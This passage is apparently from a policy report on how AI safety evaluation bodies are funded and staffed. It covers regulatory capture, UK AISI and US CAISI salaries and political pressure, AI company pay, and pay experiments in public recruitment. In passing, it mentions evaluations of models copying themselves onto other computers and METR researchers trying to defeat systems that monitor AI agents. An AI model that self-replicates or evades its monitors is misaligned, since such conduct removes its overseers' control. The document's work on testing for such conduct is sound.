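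Free computing credits create a similar reliance, because the donor can decline to renew them. The body could use the proceeds of a levy to buy computing power from a supplier it chooses. It might still buy from Google or Microsoft, which both develop AI and rent out computing power.

Securing access to models requires a legal duty on developers to provide it. A levy would not secure access, and the duty would work equally well for a body that took no industry money. Taxpayers fund AISI, and it still relies on developers' goodwill for access. The need for access is therefore a much stronger argument for legal powers than against industry funding.

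SAFA's members could promise access in a contract. But if SAFA could only punish members by expelling them, a company could avoid a test by accepting expulsion.

### A shared outlook

Evaluators may also favour the industry because they share the views of people who work in it. *Both eyes open* (2023), a paper on using competing private regulators to make AI safer, notes that people qualified to regulate an industry often have the qualifications and contacts to work in it. This can lead to "group-think about what the risks are". An evaluator might, for example, share former colleagues' belief that a careful company should stay ahead of careless ones, and so hesitate to delay its next model. The paper suggests that many private regulators with overlapping duties would be harder to capture than one, but it does not claim to have solved the problem, and its model leaves out capture.

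A levy would not change the staff's outlook. Market-rate pay could bring that outlook closer to the companies' by attracting more of their employees, but a public body that hired the same people would have the same problem.

Insiders also bring knowledge that protects against capture. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make an industry prone to capture its regulators: rapid innovation, concentrated resources and better information on the industry's side. Well-paid experts reduce the industry's information advantage because they can tell when a company's explanation is wrong. Paying them with industry money might therefore weaken one cause of capture while adding another. Critics who would refuse the money need to explain how else a regulator would hire these experts.

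SAFA would have few outsiders to challenge a shared view. Its working group considered people from government and non-profit research for senior posts, which could help, but no agency would be able to overrule them.

### Large members against smaller rivals

Dependence can also make an evaluator too strict, if strict rules hurt its funders' competitors more than its funders. Wilkins warns that companies can use "safety" as a moat. For example, a rule might require every developer to be able to monitor how people use its model and withdraw it if necessary. A company that runs the model on its own servers can comply, but a developer that publishes the model for anyone to download can't, because it has no control over the copies. A real danger might justify such a rule, which makes it hard to tell whether its supporters are protecting the public or their market share.

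A levy charged as a flat fee would weigh most on small developers, while a percentage of revenue would be much easier for them to bear. Levies usually come with compulsory membership, which stops large companies from leaving but also binds their rivals to whatever rules the large companies have managed to shape. A captured body could do more damage if it had stronger legal powers.

SAFA has no power over non-members, but it could still affect them if customers, insurers or governments began asking for approval from its certified auditors. Meta and most open-source developers, which SAFA did not expect to assess in its first round, would then face standards they had no part in writing.

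### Two studies of capture in AI policy

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms that AI companies use to influence regulation, including lobbying, private meetings and "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Researchers had shared 25 of these in a private forum. The other 75 were Reuters reports from around the time of three global AI summits and the negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Two members of the team read each article independently and then discussed their differences. The team counted 249 instances of the mechanisms, with at least one in 89 of the 100 articles.

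The results show how varied the tactics are, but not how often companies capture regulators. Readers initially agreed little, marking exactly the same mechanisms in 21 articles and no mechanism in common in 35. The results also depended heavily on which articles were selected, with lobbying appearing in 40% of those from the forum and 3% of those from Reuters. Some of the mechanisms, such as complaining publicly about unfair rules, are only attempts at influence and may fail. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that they do not measure the extent of capture or establish what causes it.

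The study is also only indirectly about funding. Its list does not include a regulator's reliance on fees from the companies it oversees, and a quiet threat to a regulator's budget would rarely reach the news. The closest entry is standard-setting by consortia that leave out other interested parties. SAFA would fit that description unless it gave outsiders a real say.

In *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues used a narrower definition of capture, which requires industry influence to result in a policy outcome that harms the public interest. In January and February 2024 they conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts, including congressional staff, academics and think-tank researchers. They approached nobody then affiliated with a developer of general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed the experts a table of possible channels of influence, asked them to add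 any that were missing, and then asked which mattered most in AI policy.

Experts in 15 of the 17 interviews named agenda-setting, or influencing which issues policymakers consider. Direct advocacy came up in 13, influence over academic research in 10, and management of the information policymakers receive in nine. The media and the industry's high status among policymakers each came up in seven. Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured US AI policy, though many were concerned about how much influence companies had. A majority worried about regulation being too weak, whereas much public discussion of capture is about strict rules that keep out competitors. Wei and colleagues also question the sincerity of companies that complain of capture when the complaint suits their interests. That caution applies to Meta and Cohere, which compete with SAFA's founders.

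Seventeen interviews are a small sample, and they took place two years before the current proposals. The numbers show how many experts named a channel of influence, partly in response to a prepared list, and are weak evidence of how powerful it is. Still, experts named agenda-setting often, which supports the critics' concern about who chooses the tests. A levy would do little to address that concern.

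Wei and colleagues recommend more technical expertise in government and civil society, and independent funding for work on AI. They also want stricter transparency and ethics rules, better access to policymakers for civil society, and procedural safeguards. Expertise and independent funding will be hard to combine while AI companies are almost the only employers paying market rates.

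## The case for public money with higher pay

Governments could raise evaluators' pay with public money instead of accepting industry funding. Supporters of this third view treat the pay ceiling as a political choice. Ministers or legislators can exempt technical jobs from the normal pay scale, speed up recruitment and give the evaluation body a larger budget. If they think AI companies should bear the cost, they can tax the companies and pay evaluators out of general revenue, so that no evaluator's salary depends on a particular company.

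The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy think tank, applies this view to the United States in *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security*. It proposes enlarging the Commerce Department's testing centre and giving it steady funding, competitive pay and special hiring powers.

A government body would also have some advantages over a private one. OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* points out that the federal government has capabilities no company can replicate, including access to classified intelligence. This access matters for tests of biological or cyber risk because evaluators need to know what hostile groups can already do without AI. Staff of a private body could apply for security clearances, but the government would decide who got them.

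A national government could easily afford the salaries, since 200 engineers at Thomas's rate would cost less than a tenth of the SEC's annual budget. The obstacle, as Thomas said, is that legislators are reluctant to pay civil servants that much.

### AISI's salaries

The UK has gone further in this direction than the United States. The AI Security Institute's *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to researchers and engineers, puts most technical offers between £65,000 and £145,000. Each salary combines civil service base pay with a "technical allowance". According to the institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, staff receive both in their normal pay and can spend the allowance however they like.

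| Level | Total salary | Base salary | Technical allowance | Allowance as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | £65,000–£75,000 | £39,850 | £25,150–£35,150 | 39–47% |
| 4 | £85,000–£95,000 | £47,355 | £37,645–£47,645 | 44–50% |
| 5 | £105,000–£115,000 | £61,620 | £43,380–£53,380 | 41–46% |
| 6 | £125,000–£135,000 | £74,605 | £50,395–£60,395 | 40–45% |
| 7 | £145,000 | £74,605 | £70,395 | 49% |

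The allowance lets AISI pay an engineer nearly twice the base salary without raising the pay of every other civil servant in the same grade. These posts are also outside the pay framework that covers the government's other digital and data specialists. One drawback is that AISI's 28.97% pension contribution applies only to the base salary. At Level 7 it comes to about £21,600 a year, about half of what it would be on the full salary.

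The top of the range has not risen recently. The AI Security Institute's *Research Director*, a 2025 advert, already gave £105,000 to £145,000 as the usual pay for senior technical staff, though AISI was willing to pay more for that post. An AISI advert from February 2026 lists a lower base salary at Level 3, £35,720, but the same total. The allowance seems to shrink by the same amount when the base rises.

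AISI will pay much more for its leaders. In June 2026 it advertised for a chief research officer to run the institute alongside its director, at a salary of £230,000 to £240,000, which is more than the prime minister earns. The AI Security Institute's *Chief Research Officer* advert lists a pension contribution of £66,631, which is 28.97% of the full £230,000, so the salary doesn't appear to rely on an allowance.

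At recent exchange rates, £145,000 is about $190,000 and £230,000 is about $300,000. Most of AISI's technical staff therefore probably earn less than the US federal pay ceiling of about $197,000. AI companies pay more in San Francisco than in London, so the same salary would attract fewer people there. Even so, the pay ceiling can't be the only reason the American centre is so much smaller.

There seems to be no public comparison of salaries at the AI Security Institute (AISI) with those at London's AI companies. The best evidence of a gap is *AISI Pay and Reward Lead*, the institute's advert for someone to work on pay and retention. It lists both among the top priorities of AISI's director and chief technical officer, and describes the problems as "complex and novel". The new employee would collect market data and develop "non-standard" ways to reward staff. The job pays £44,620, which is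 less than the technical allowance alone at Level 6.

### Hiring outside the usual rules

Slow hiring was another obstacle. The British civil service normally has to appoint people on merit after a fair and open competition, which can take months. In 2024 AISI told the Civil Service Commission, which enforces this rule, that the people it wanted were used to starting a job about a week after applying. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) describes what they agreed.

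The law allows the Commission to exempt an appointment from open competition if the needs of the civil service justify it. For AISI, the Commission tried "Class Approvals", which let the institute fill a small number of posts of a specified type this way, provided it gave candidates several technical and behavioural interviews and reported regularly on how it used the approvals. The Commission was satisfied with the results, so it raised the number of exceptions and offered the same arrangement to other public bodies.

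Exceptions carry some risk of favouritism. An institute that hires without open competition may choose people its staff already know, and in a field this small many of those people will have worked at the same few companies. The interviews and the Commission's monitoring reduce that risk. The Commission also publishes the exceptions it approves, but only for senior posts, so outsiders cannot check the rest.

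The Commission, one of the two bodies responsible, presents this as a success but doesn't say how many people AISI hired this way or how long each appointment took. The exceptions help AISI recruit people quickly, but they cover fixed periods, so they do little to keep staff.

### What AISI has produced, and whether its staff stay

By June 2026 AISI had more than 100 technical staff, which it calls the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its annual budget is about eight times that of its American counterpart, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report. That puts AISI's budget at roughly $80 million.

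Salaries probably take up less than a third of AISI's budget. If 100 technical staff all earned £145,000, their pay and pensions would cost about £17 million, or around $22 million. AISI could therefore raise technical pay considerably by spending less on other things or asking for a modest budget increase. It could not match Thomas's figure, because 100 engineers at $1 million each would cost more than the whole institute does now.

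The chief research officer advert also lists AISI's achievements. AISI says its tests of unreleased models have led developers to make them safer. It has also publicly released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, and launched the Alignment Project, which has awarded more than £27 million to over 60 research teams. Employers describe themselves favourably in job adverts, and outsiders cannot easily check the claim about safer models because that work takes place in private.

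AISI's publications are easier to judge. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models with PhD-level experts at writing laboratory protocols in chemistry and biology. It also covers simplified versions of two tasks that are more alarming, in which a model speeds up AI research or copies itself onto other computers. AISI found that models had passed its expert baselines in biology, chemistry and cyber security, and it published these findings even though they were inconvenient for companies that wanted to present their models as safe.

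This record is good evidence that a government can build a capable technical team while paying well below market rates. It doesn't show that the team is as good as it would be with higher salaries, or that AISI can keep it.

There are no published figures on how many people leave AISI each year. Its careers page quotes Geoffrey Irving as its former chief scientist and Yarin Gal as its former research director, but it doesn't explain their departures, and two are too few to establish a turnover rate. AISI's own expectations are modest. It asked candidates for research director to stay at least a year, and it expects the same minimum from its chief research officer.

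### US agencies with their own pay scales

The SEC is one of several agencies outside the General Schedule. In 1989, after many savings and loan associations failed, Congress let the bank regulators set their own pay but told them to keep it comparable across their agencies. In 2002 it gave similar freedom to the SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures and other derivatives markets.

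These agencies are funded in different ways. The main federal bank regulators are funded largely by fees and insurance premiums from banks, and the SEC's fees cover its budget. The futures regulator is the most useful precedent for the third view because taxpayers fund it through ordinary appropriations, yet it pays more than the General Schedule allows.

However, these salaries are still far below market-rate pay for AI engineers. The SEC's maximum for ordinary staff is nearly 50% higher than the general federal ceiling and about the same as the salary of AISI's chief research officer. Both governments have so far gone no higher than about $300,000.

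CAISI can use some special hiring methods without a new pay scale. With direct-hire authority, a federal agency can skip parts of the usual competition when candidates are scarce. It can also fill some posts in the "excepted service", where it follows its own hiring procedures. Both methods save time, but neither raises the pay ceiling by itself.

The Intergovernmental Personnel Act is more helpful on pay. It lets agencies borrow staff from universities and some non-profits for two years, with a possible extension to four, and reimburse their existing salaries even if they exceed the federal pay ceiling. The act does not cover employees of private companies, so CAISSI could borrow a professor but not an engineer from Google.

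### What Amodei's plan says about money and staff

Dario Amodei's comparison with the Federal Aviation Administration makes him sound like he supports the third view. The agency gets most of its money from taxes on air travel, which Congress appropriates, and in the 1990s Congress freed it from many of the usual personnel rules.

In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposes requiring companies to have their most powerful models tested for four dangers: cyber attacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. Either a government agency or private organisations that the government authorises and inspects could do the testing. Amodei does not choose between these options, and he gives no budget, number of evaluators or pay figure for either.

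Anthropic's accompanying framework is closer to the private version. Each large developer would engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and a government agency would have authority to act on the results but would not necessarily run the tests. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says governments and industry should together make sure evaluators "have funding".

Under a draft bill that Anthropic took to Congress in the autumn, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they evaluate could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the results, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator that found an imminent risk of the kinds listed in the bill would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing its assessment. The payment rule would stop a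 company from offering a bonus for a good report, but would not by itself stop it from choosing a more lenient evaluator the following year.

In September, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access similar to employees' (*We Must Pace the Frontier*, 2026). He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. The comparison is a stronger argument for public money than for his own plan, because bank supervisors work for public authorities with their own pay scales, while METR is a private non-profit. By November, he wanted Congress to write embedded evaluators into law (*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, 2026).

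Amodei and Hassabis propose different models, but both would let industry pay for much of the testing. They differ mainly over the government's power to block a release, and over whether companies would pay one common body or each hire their own evaluator.

### CAISSI's dependence on politicians

The main objection to public money is that it replaces dependence on companies with dependence on politicians. Whoever controls the government can cut an evaluator's budget, replace its director or keep its findings private. CAISI's record in 2026 strongly supports this objection.

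Congress allocates the centre $10 million a year. That would pay about 50 people at the federal ceiling or ten of Thomas's engineers, with nothing left for computing power. The centre has also lacked stable leadership. In April the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Collins (2026), in *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned*, found no public explanation for his departure. The head of the parent institute has since also served as the centre's acting director.

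The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems were performing. By August, members of Congress were asking why. The Associated Press reported in November that the centre still wasn't publishing its research.

Meanwhile the White House became more involved in the centre's daily work. In October the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relayed a report by The Information. They would answer to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Six months earlier, the commerce secretary had invited both men to help manage the centre. A White House official blamed the change on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. In November two former officials told the Associated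 Press that the centre's staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

Critics quoted by ABC News feared that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to please the technology industry. If they were right, public money would not have protected the centre from the companies, which could lobby the president's staff instead of threatening to withhold a fee. Others thought being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money.

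There is no public evidence so far that anyone changed a particular result. The reports may have stopped for political reasons, or because the centre, with a tiny budget, recent departures and no permanent director, struggled to produce them. In either case, the public has lost access to the results.

However, the political pressure came mainly through the White House's control over appointments and reporting lines, not through funding. Congress, which controls the centre's budget, was asking for the reports. The White House would have the same control over a federal agency funded by a levy on AI companies. This is therefore more an argument against putting evaluators directly under the executive than against funding them with taxes. A publicly funded body with its own board would be less exposed to that pressure.

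AISI is open to some of the same pressure. It is part of a government department, and its adverts promote its "direct lines to No. 10", the prime minister's office. A future prime minister could use those lines to discourage an awkward report. AISI is still publishing, but that may be due more to the attitude of recent British governments than to any legal protection.

### Putting the centre into law

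One response is to establish the American centre in law. On 25 June 2026 the US House science committee unanimously approved a bill to do this by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called that "insufficient" and proposed an amendment for $100 million, but withdrew it because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

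Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan led a broader, more generous draft bill. It would provide $300 million over three years and let the centre pay those experts more than the usual federal limits, according to the trade publication Cybersecurity Dive. If the centre employed 200 of them at the SEC's maximum for ordinary staff, their salaries would cost about $58 million a year. That would leave $42 million of each year's $100 million for computing power and everything else. The bill could therefore fund a serious evaluation body at well below $1 million an engineer.

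But the Cato Institute notes that the draft's provisions for the centre would expire after three years. An engineer deciding whether to leave an AI company might reasonably want a longer guarantee. Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026, and any bill that has not passed lapses when the new Congress meets in January.

Establishing the centre in law would give it some protection. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* argues that a hostile administration could not easily get rid of it, and that the added stability might attract talent. The article's account of the dispute over Anthropic's models shows why the centre needs protection. Bessent and Wiles pressed the Commerce Department to help restore access to the models, while another White House official pushed for terms more favourable to industry.

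Even with a statute, Congress would decide each year how much of the authorised money to provide, and a president could dismiss the centre's leaders. Congress could do more about secrecy by requiring the centre to publish its results, except for dangerous details. An administration could evade this duty only by breaking the law or stretching the exception.

Some of the companies that the centre tests also want it to be stronger. By August OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. This weakens the suspicion that AI companies always prefer a poorly funded public tester, though OpenAI gave up nothing by asking, and a well-staffed centre could help it avoid another improvised negotiation like the one in June. OpenAI's blueprint also asks Congress to override state AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, observed that the blueprint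 describes the override in far more detail than the institutions that would assess the models, which it largely leaves to policymakers to build.

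## Does pay decide who will work at an evaluation body?

People who want AI companies to fund evaluation and people who want taxpayers to fund it agree that evaluators should earn more, and both assume that higher pay would bring in the people who now build the models. The size of the pay gap makes this less certain. An evaluation body could pay its engineers three times the US federal ceiling and still spend less than half as much on each of them as Anthropic spends on its average employee.

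### What AI companies pay

AI companies rarely publish pay by job, but Anthropic had to disclose its total staff costs before it sold shares to the public in November. It spent more than $1.7 billion on about 5,300 employees in the third quarter of 2026, including $1.1 billion in shares, according to IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), a Chinese summary of a Business Insider report. *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (Kabir, 2026) puts the average at $106,920 per employee a month, or about $1.28 million a year.

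About $830,000 of that yearly figure is shares. The other $450,000 covers salary, bonuses, benefits and payroll taxes, so the average salary must be less than $450,000. These averages include sales and office staff, and researchers and engineers probably get more.

OpenAI seems to pay even better. Fortune (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that the company's share awards averaged $1.5 million for each of its roughly 4,000 employees in 2025. The Israeli technology site CTech reported that employees also received high salaries and that some researchers and engineers got one-off bonuses of several million dollars.

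The accounts of OpenAI's British subsidiary allow a rough comparison with AISI, which recruits in the same city. *Staff at OpenAI's UK arm cost £2.3m each on average in 2025* (Ingham, 2026) reports that the subsidiary had an average of 110 employees that year and spent £87.3 million on wages and salaries and £168 million on shares. That is about £794,000 in wages and £1.5 million in shares per person. The wages probably include one-off bonuses, so they might be lower in a normal year. Even half of £794,000 would be well over twice what AISI usually offers its most senior engineers.

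The best-known offers are larger still, but they went to very few people. In July 2025 Meta reportedly offered leading researchers up to $100 million to join its new laboratory. According to *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the AI labour market, a Meta spokesman denied that anyone had received a signing bonus of that size and said the figure combined several kinds of pay.

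Non-profit evaluators pay far more than governments. METR's 2026 job advert *Member of Technical Staff, Evaluation Execution* offers $286,000 to $503,000 to run tests on frontier models and report the results. An earlier METR advert for a research lead offered $250,000 to $450,000, so pay there has probably risen. METR would also pay exceptional researchers well above its usual range, according to its *Member of Technical Staff, Research*.

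| Employer | Cash per person per year | Shares per person per year |
|---|---|---|
| US federal agency, at the pay ceiling | $197,000 | None |
| AISI, top technical band | £145,000 (about $190,000) | None |
| METR, advertised salary for an evaluator | $286,000–$503,000 | None |
| Anthropic, average of all staff, third quarter of 2026 at an annual rate | About $450,000, including benefits and payroll taxes | About $830,000 |
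| OpenAI, average of all staff, 2025 | Not public | About $1.5 million |
| OpenAI's UK subsidiary, average of all staff, 2025 | £794,000 (about $1.04 million), probably including one-off bonuses | £1.5 million (about $2 million) |

These figures make Thomas's estimate of $1 million for a good AI engineer look reasonable, but only if it includes shares. As a salary, it would be about twice the top of METR's advertised range.

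### Which part of the gap a levy could close

METR promises "base salaries competitive with top AI labs" on its *Careers* page, and this seems roughly true from the table. The middle of METR's range is about $395,000, which is probably close to Anthropic's average salary and bonus. METR pays these salaries mostly from donations, so an evaluator can match the companies' salaries without a levy, at least while it is small and its donors are generous.

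Government bodies are much further behind. Raising one engineer's pay from the federal ceiling to the top of METR's range would cost about $306,000 a year, or $31 million for 100 engineers. A levy or ordinary taxes could easily raise that, but a federal agency could not pay the higher salaries until Congress lifted the ceiling.

Shares are harder to replace. If an engineer receives $800,000 in shares and the company's value triples, the shares are worth $2.4 million. An evaluation body has no shares to give. It could pay the $800,000 in cash, but the engineer would lose the chance of the larger gain, and the body would have to raise the money, whereas a company only has to issue more shares. Giving 150 engineers cash equal to Anthropic's average share award would cost about $125 million a year.

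Whether pay deters someone from moving also depends on how long they have worked at an AI company. These companies usually hand over shares in stages, and employees who leave early lose the shares they have not yet received. A recent recruit may therefore give up several million dollars by moving to an evaluator, while a colleague who joined in 2022 may already have enough money not to care about salary. 宁 points out that employees of unlisted companies can sell their shares only when an outside buyer appears. Anthropic's stock market listing should make selling much easier, which may free some of its longest-serving staff to take lower-paid work.

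An evaluator may not need to match the highest offers, because companies make them for reasons that don't apply to testing. 宁 argues that a company bids according to what it would lose if a rival hired the person. Training a frontier model can cost more than $100 million, so someone who can prevent a failed training run is worth almost any salary. Evaluation bodies don't train frontier models. In its job advert, METR asks evaluators for strong software engineering, speed and close attention to detail, and lists "research understanding and taste" only as nice to have. Many people at AI companies have the skills METR asks for but have never received an offer like Meta's.

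### Experiments on pay and public recruitment

Nobody seems to have tested how pay affects recruitment to AI evaluation bodies. Economists have run experiments on recruitment to other public jobs, mostly in poorer countries.

In 2011 Mexico's government wanted to hire 350 community development agents for some of its poorest and most violent areas. The agents would look for gaps in public services and work with local authorities to fill them. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2013) used the recruitment drive to test the effects of higher pay. The government advertised the job at colleges in 106 places, offering 5,000 pesos a month (about $500 at the time) in 65 of them, chosen at random, and 3,750 pesos in the other 41.

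The 2,254 applicants then took a three-hour exam covering intelligence, personality and interest in public service. J-PAL, a research network that runs experiments on poverty, summarizes the results in *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Applicants from the higher-wage places scored 0.19 standard deviations better on the intelligence test, so the average one would have beaten about 58% of applicants from the lower-wage places. They had also earned 22% more in their previous jobs and scored slightly higher, by 0.09 standard deviations, on motivation for public service. Higher pay had therefore attracted abler applicants who were no less public-spirited.

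The researchers also randomised which eligible applicants received an offer. The acceptance rate was 42.9% at the lower wage and about 58% at the higher wage. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated that the elasticity of labour supply was around 2, which means that an employer that raised wages by 10% could hire about 20% more people.

Higher pay also made up for a job's drawbacks. At the lower wage, every extra ten kilometres from home cut the acceptance rate by 2.7 percentage points, and moving the job from the most to the least developed municipality cut it by 50 points. At the higher wage, neither distance nor the municipality's level of development made any real difference.

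The main gap in the Mexican study is that it did not track how well its recruits worked. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent?* (2020), by Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, did so in Zambia, where the government was recruiting for a new type of community health worker in 48 districts. The recruitment posters stressed the chance of a career in some districts and service to the community in the others. The salary was the same everywhere, so the experiment tested the effect of career ambition more than the effect of pay.

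The career posters did attract applicants who cared less about helping others, on average, but those were mostly weaker candidates, whom the recruiters turned down. The people hired through the career posters were more able than those hired through the community posters and just as public-spirited. They also did the job better, and child malnutrition in their areas was 25% lower.

Deserranno found a drawback to higher pay in Uganda, in *Financial Incentives as Signals* (2019). The job, promoting health in villages, was again new, and candidates knew little about it. Deserranno varied what they heard about their likely earnings. Higher figures attracted more applicants and made posts easier to fill. But candidates took them as a sign that the job did less good for the community, and the most public-spirited people became less likely to apply. Those people turned out to stay longer and perform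 better, so the employer lost some of its best potential workers.

The Ugandan and Mexican results conflict on motivation, perhaps because candidates differed in what they already knew about the job. Nobody in Uganda had held the job before, so expected earnings were one of the few clues to its purpose. A new body such as SAFA would be in a similar position. If it used AI companies' money to offer very high salaries, some of the people most worried about AI might conclude that it served the companies. METR and AISI are already well known in their field, so a pay rise would probably change few people's view of them.

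### How far village health workers can stand in for AI researchers

The experiments are reasonably reassuring about whether good pay attracts the wrong people. In Zambia, careful selection solved most of the problem, and evaluation bodies already select carefully. METR's hiring process, for example, can include a coding test, a take-home task, several interviews and a trial of about two days in the office.

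These findings are a much weaker guide to how many AI researchers would move. In Mexico the applicants had previously earned 4,276 pesos a month on average, so the lower offer was 12% below their old pay and the higher one was 17% above it. The federal pay ceiling for an AI engineer is about 15% of Anthropic's average cost per employee, and the top of METR's range is 39% of it. No experiment has tested raising an offer from a tiny fraction of someone's current pay to a somewhat larger fraction, and the estimated elasticity of 2 may be badly wrong when the offers are so far below current pay.

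AI researchers can also act on their motives without leaving industry. An engineer who worries about dangerous models can work on safety at Anthropic and keep their shares, whereas a Mexican graduate who wanted to improve public services had few employers to choose from. Mission is therefore probably a weaker attraction at an evaluation body than at a rural health service, unless the engineer thinks testing from outside is more useful.

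Recent movement between AI companies gives more direct evidence of how these workers behave. Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785, according to figures from the data provider People in AI that 宁 cites. Kabir reports that one researcher, whom Meta had recruited with a package reportedly worth more than $1 billion, left after a year. High pay did not keep these people, although many of them may have left for equally high pay elsewhere. Anthropic's research staff grew by about 150%, and their median time in the job was 0.8 years. A company that more than doubles in a year will have mostly new staff, so the short tenure is weak evidence of how likely they are to leave.

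### Other reasons to take or refuse the job

AISI has built its team in a city where OpenAI's wage bill per employee is over five times AISI's usual maximum pay, so some capable people will work for much less than AI companies pay. But AISI has not published how many people turned it down, or how many of them would have accepted a higher salary. Its leaders' worries about pay and retention suggest that they don't think the mission alone is enough to attract and keep staff.

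Evaluators can offer staff kinds of access that AI companies can't. An Anthropic employee normally sees only Anthropic's unreleased models, while an evaluator may test several companies' models. METR's *Member of Technical Staff, Cyberforensics* describes how METR has started placing researchers inside AI companies, where they investigate incidents and try to defeat the systems that monitor AI agents. Someone who wants to know how dangerous these models are may find that access worth a large pay cut. But the companies control the access. Nguyen and colleagues would tie companies' money and model access together in multi-year agreements, so that a company could not quietly withdraw either. That would make the jobs more attractive and the testing more reliable.

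Researchers who want to train large models or run very large experiments will usually find more computing power at AI companies than at any evaluator. This difference matters less to people who mainly design and run tests, provided the evaluator can run enough attempts at each task.

METR also uses its influence to recruit, telling candidates in its advert that AI companies include its results in their published safety documents and that governments use them in setting policy. It admits that its evaluations are not yet fast or reliable enough to have a fixed role in regulation, and presents that as a problem for the new employee to solve. A government-linked body could offer evaluators more power, because its findings might delay a release.

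Researchers can have this kind of influence only if people can read their findings. They also build their reputations on published work, so secrecy hurts them professionally. CAISSI's failure to publish its reports in 2026 therefore probably hurt its recruitment, and a pay rise would not have fixed that. Hassabis's proposed body would have a milder version of the problem, because it would keep its tests secret for good reason, but its staff could not show other researchers much of their best work.

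Nationality rules out some candidates. Most US civil service posts are open only to citizens, and many AI researchers in the United States are foreign. METR says it can probably sponsor a work visa that is exempt from the annual limit. A private evaluation body could do the same for most of its staff, but American security clearances normally require citizenship, so it would still need citizens for tests that use classified intelligence. Vetting can also take months, and a candidate with an offer from OpenAI may not wait.

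Location is a smaller obstacle. METR expects technical staff to be in its Berkeley office, across the bay from San Francisco, three to five days a week, which suits people who already work for nearby AI companies. A body in Washington would have to persuade many of them to move. The Mexican results suggest that money can overcome reluctance to move more easily than it can overcome doubts about whether the work is useful.

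Higher salaries also do little in the short run to increase the number of people who know how to test a model. Nguyen and colleagues propose scholarships that pay for students' training in return for a period of service, which American intelligence agencies already use because they face a similar pay gap. Nguyen and colleagues also want evaluation to offer a stable career, so that people don't treat it as a step towards a job at an AI company. Scholarships would be cheap compared with competing on salary for experienced engineers, but they would take years to produce senior staff.

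### What a well-paid evaluation body would cost

The following budget assumes 150 technical staff, somewhat more than AISI has. It adds 30% to their pay for benefits, offices and support staff, which may be too little for a body that needs very strong security. Pay of $400,000 is roughly the middle of METR's advertised range and is the best available guide to what evaluators cost. Pay of $600,000 is an assumption about what a body would offer to outbid METR and make up for a small part of the missing shares.

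The table compares the result with CAISSI's $10 million a year and with Anthropic's revenue. According to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, Anthropic took in $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which is $68 billion at an annual rate.

| Pay per person | Yearly cost of 150 staff, with overheads | Multiple of CAISSI's budget | Share of Anthropic's annualised revenue | Staff that $10 million would employ |
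|---|---|---|---|---|
| $200,000 | $39 million | 3.9 | 0.06% | 38 |
| $400,000 | $78 million | 7.8 | 0.11% | 19 |
| $600,000 | $117 million | 11.7 | 0.17% | 12 |
| $1 million | $195 million | 19.5 | 0.29% | 7 |

Evaluators don't seem to publish what they spend on computing, so any figure is a guess. Suppose the body runs 20 rounds of testing a year, each with 500 tasks and 20 attempts per task, at $50 an attempt. That comes to $10 million. Renting 1,000 advanced chips all year at $3 an hour each, to test openly published models and develop new methods, would add about $26 million. The total would then be $114 million at METR's typical pay and $153 million at $600,000.

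The cost per attempt is the weakest of these assumptions. If models work on each task for days and an attempt costs $500, the testing rounds alone would cost $100 million, and computing could overtake salaries as the largest expense. The body could then save more by choosing its tests well than by holding down pay.

Even $153 million is about 0.2% of one company's annualised revenue, and $114 million is less than 1.5 times AISI's present budget. Either sum would be a huge increase for CAISSI, which could not do much by raising salaries without a larger budget. With its current budget, it could employ about 12 people at $600,000 each, instead of 38 at $200,000.

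The industry's ability to pay could change. 宁 argues that AI salaries depend on the cash flow of the largest technology companies, and the four biggest cloud providers plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and other investment in 2026. If AI revenue fell short of their expectations, salaries would probably fall and evaluation bodies would find it easier to recruit, but a levy on that revenue would also raise less.

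A new body with this budget would probably find its first recruits at other evaluators. METR's and AISI's staff have already chosen this work, know how to do it and have no unvested company shares to lose. A salary of $600,000 would more than triple the pay of an AISI engineer on £145,000. But filling 150 posts this way would raise evaluators' pay while hardly increasing their number. To add evaluators, the new body would have to train people itself or recruit from the AI companies, where its money would go least far.

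## Do overseers go easier on the industries that fund them?

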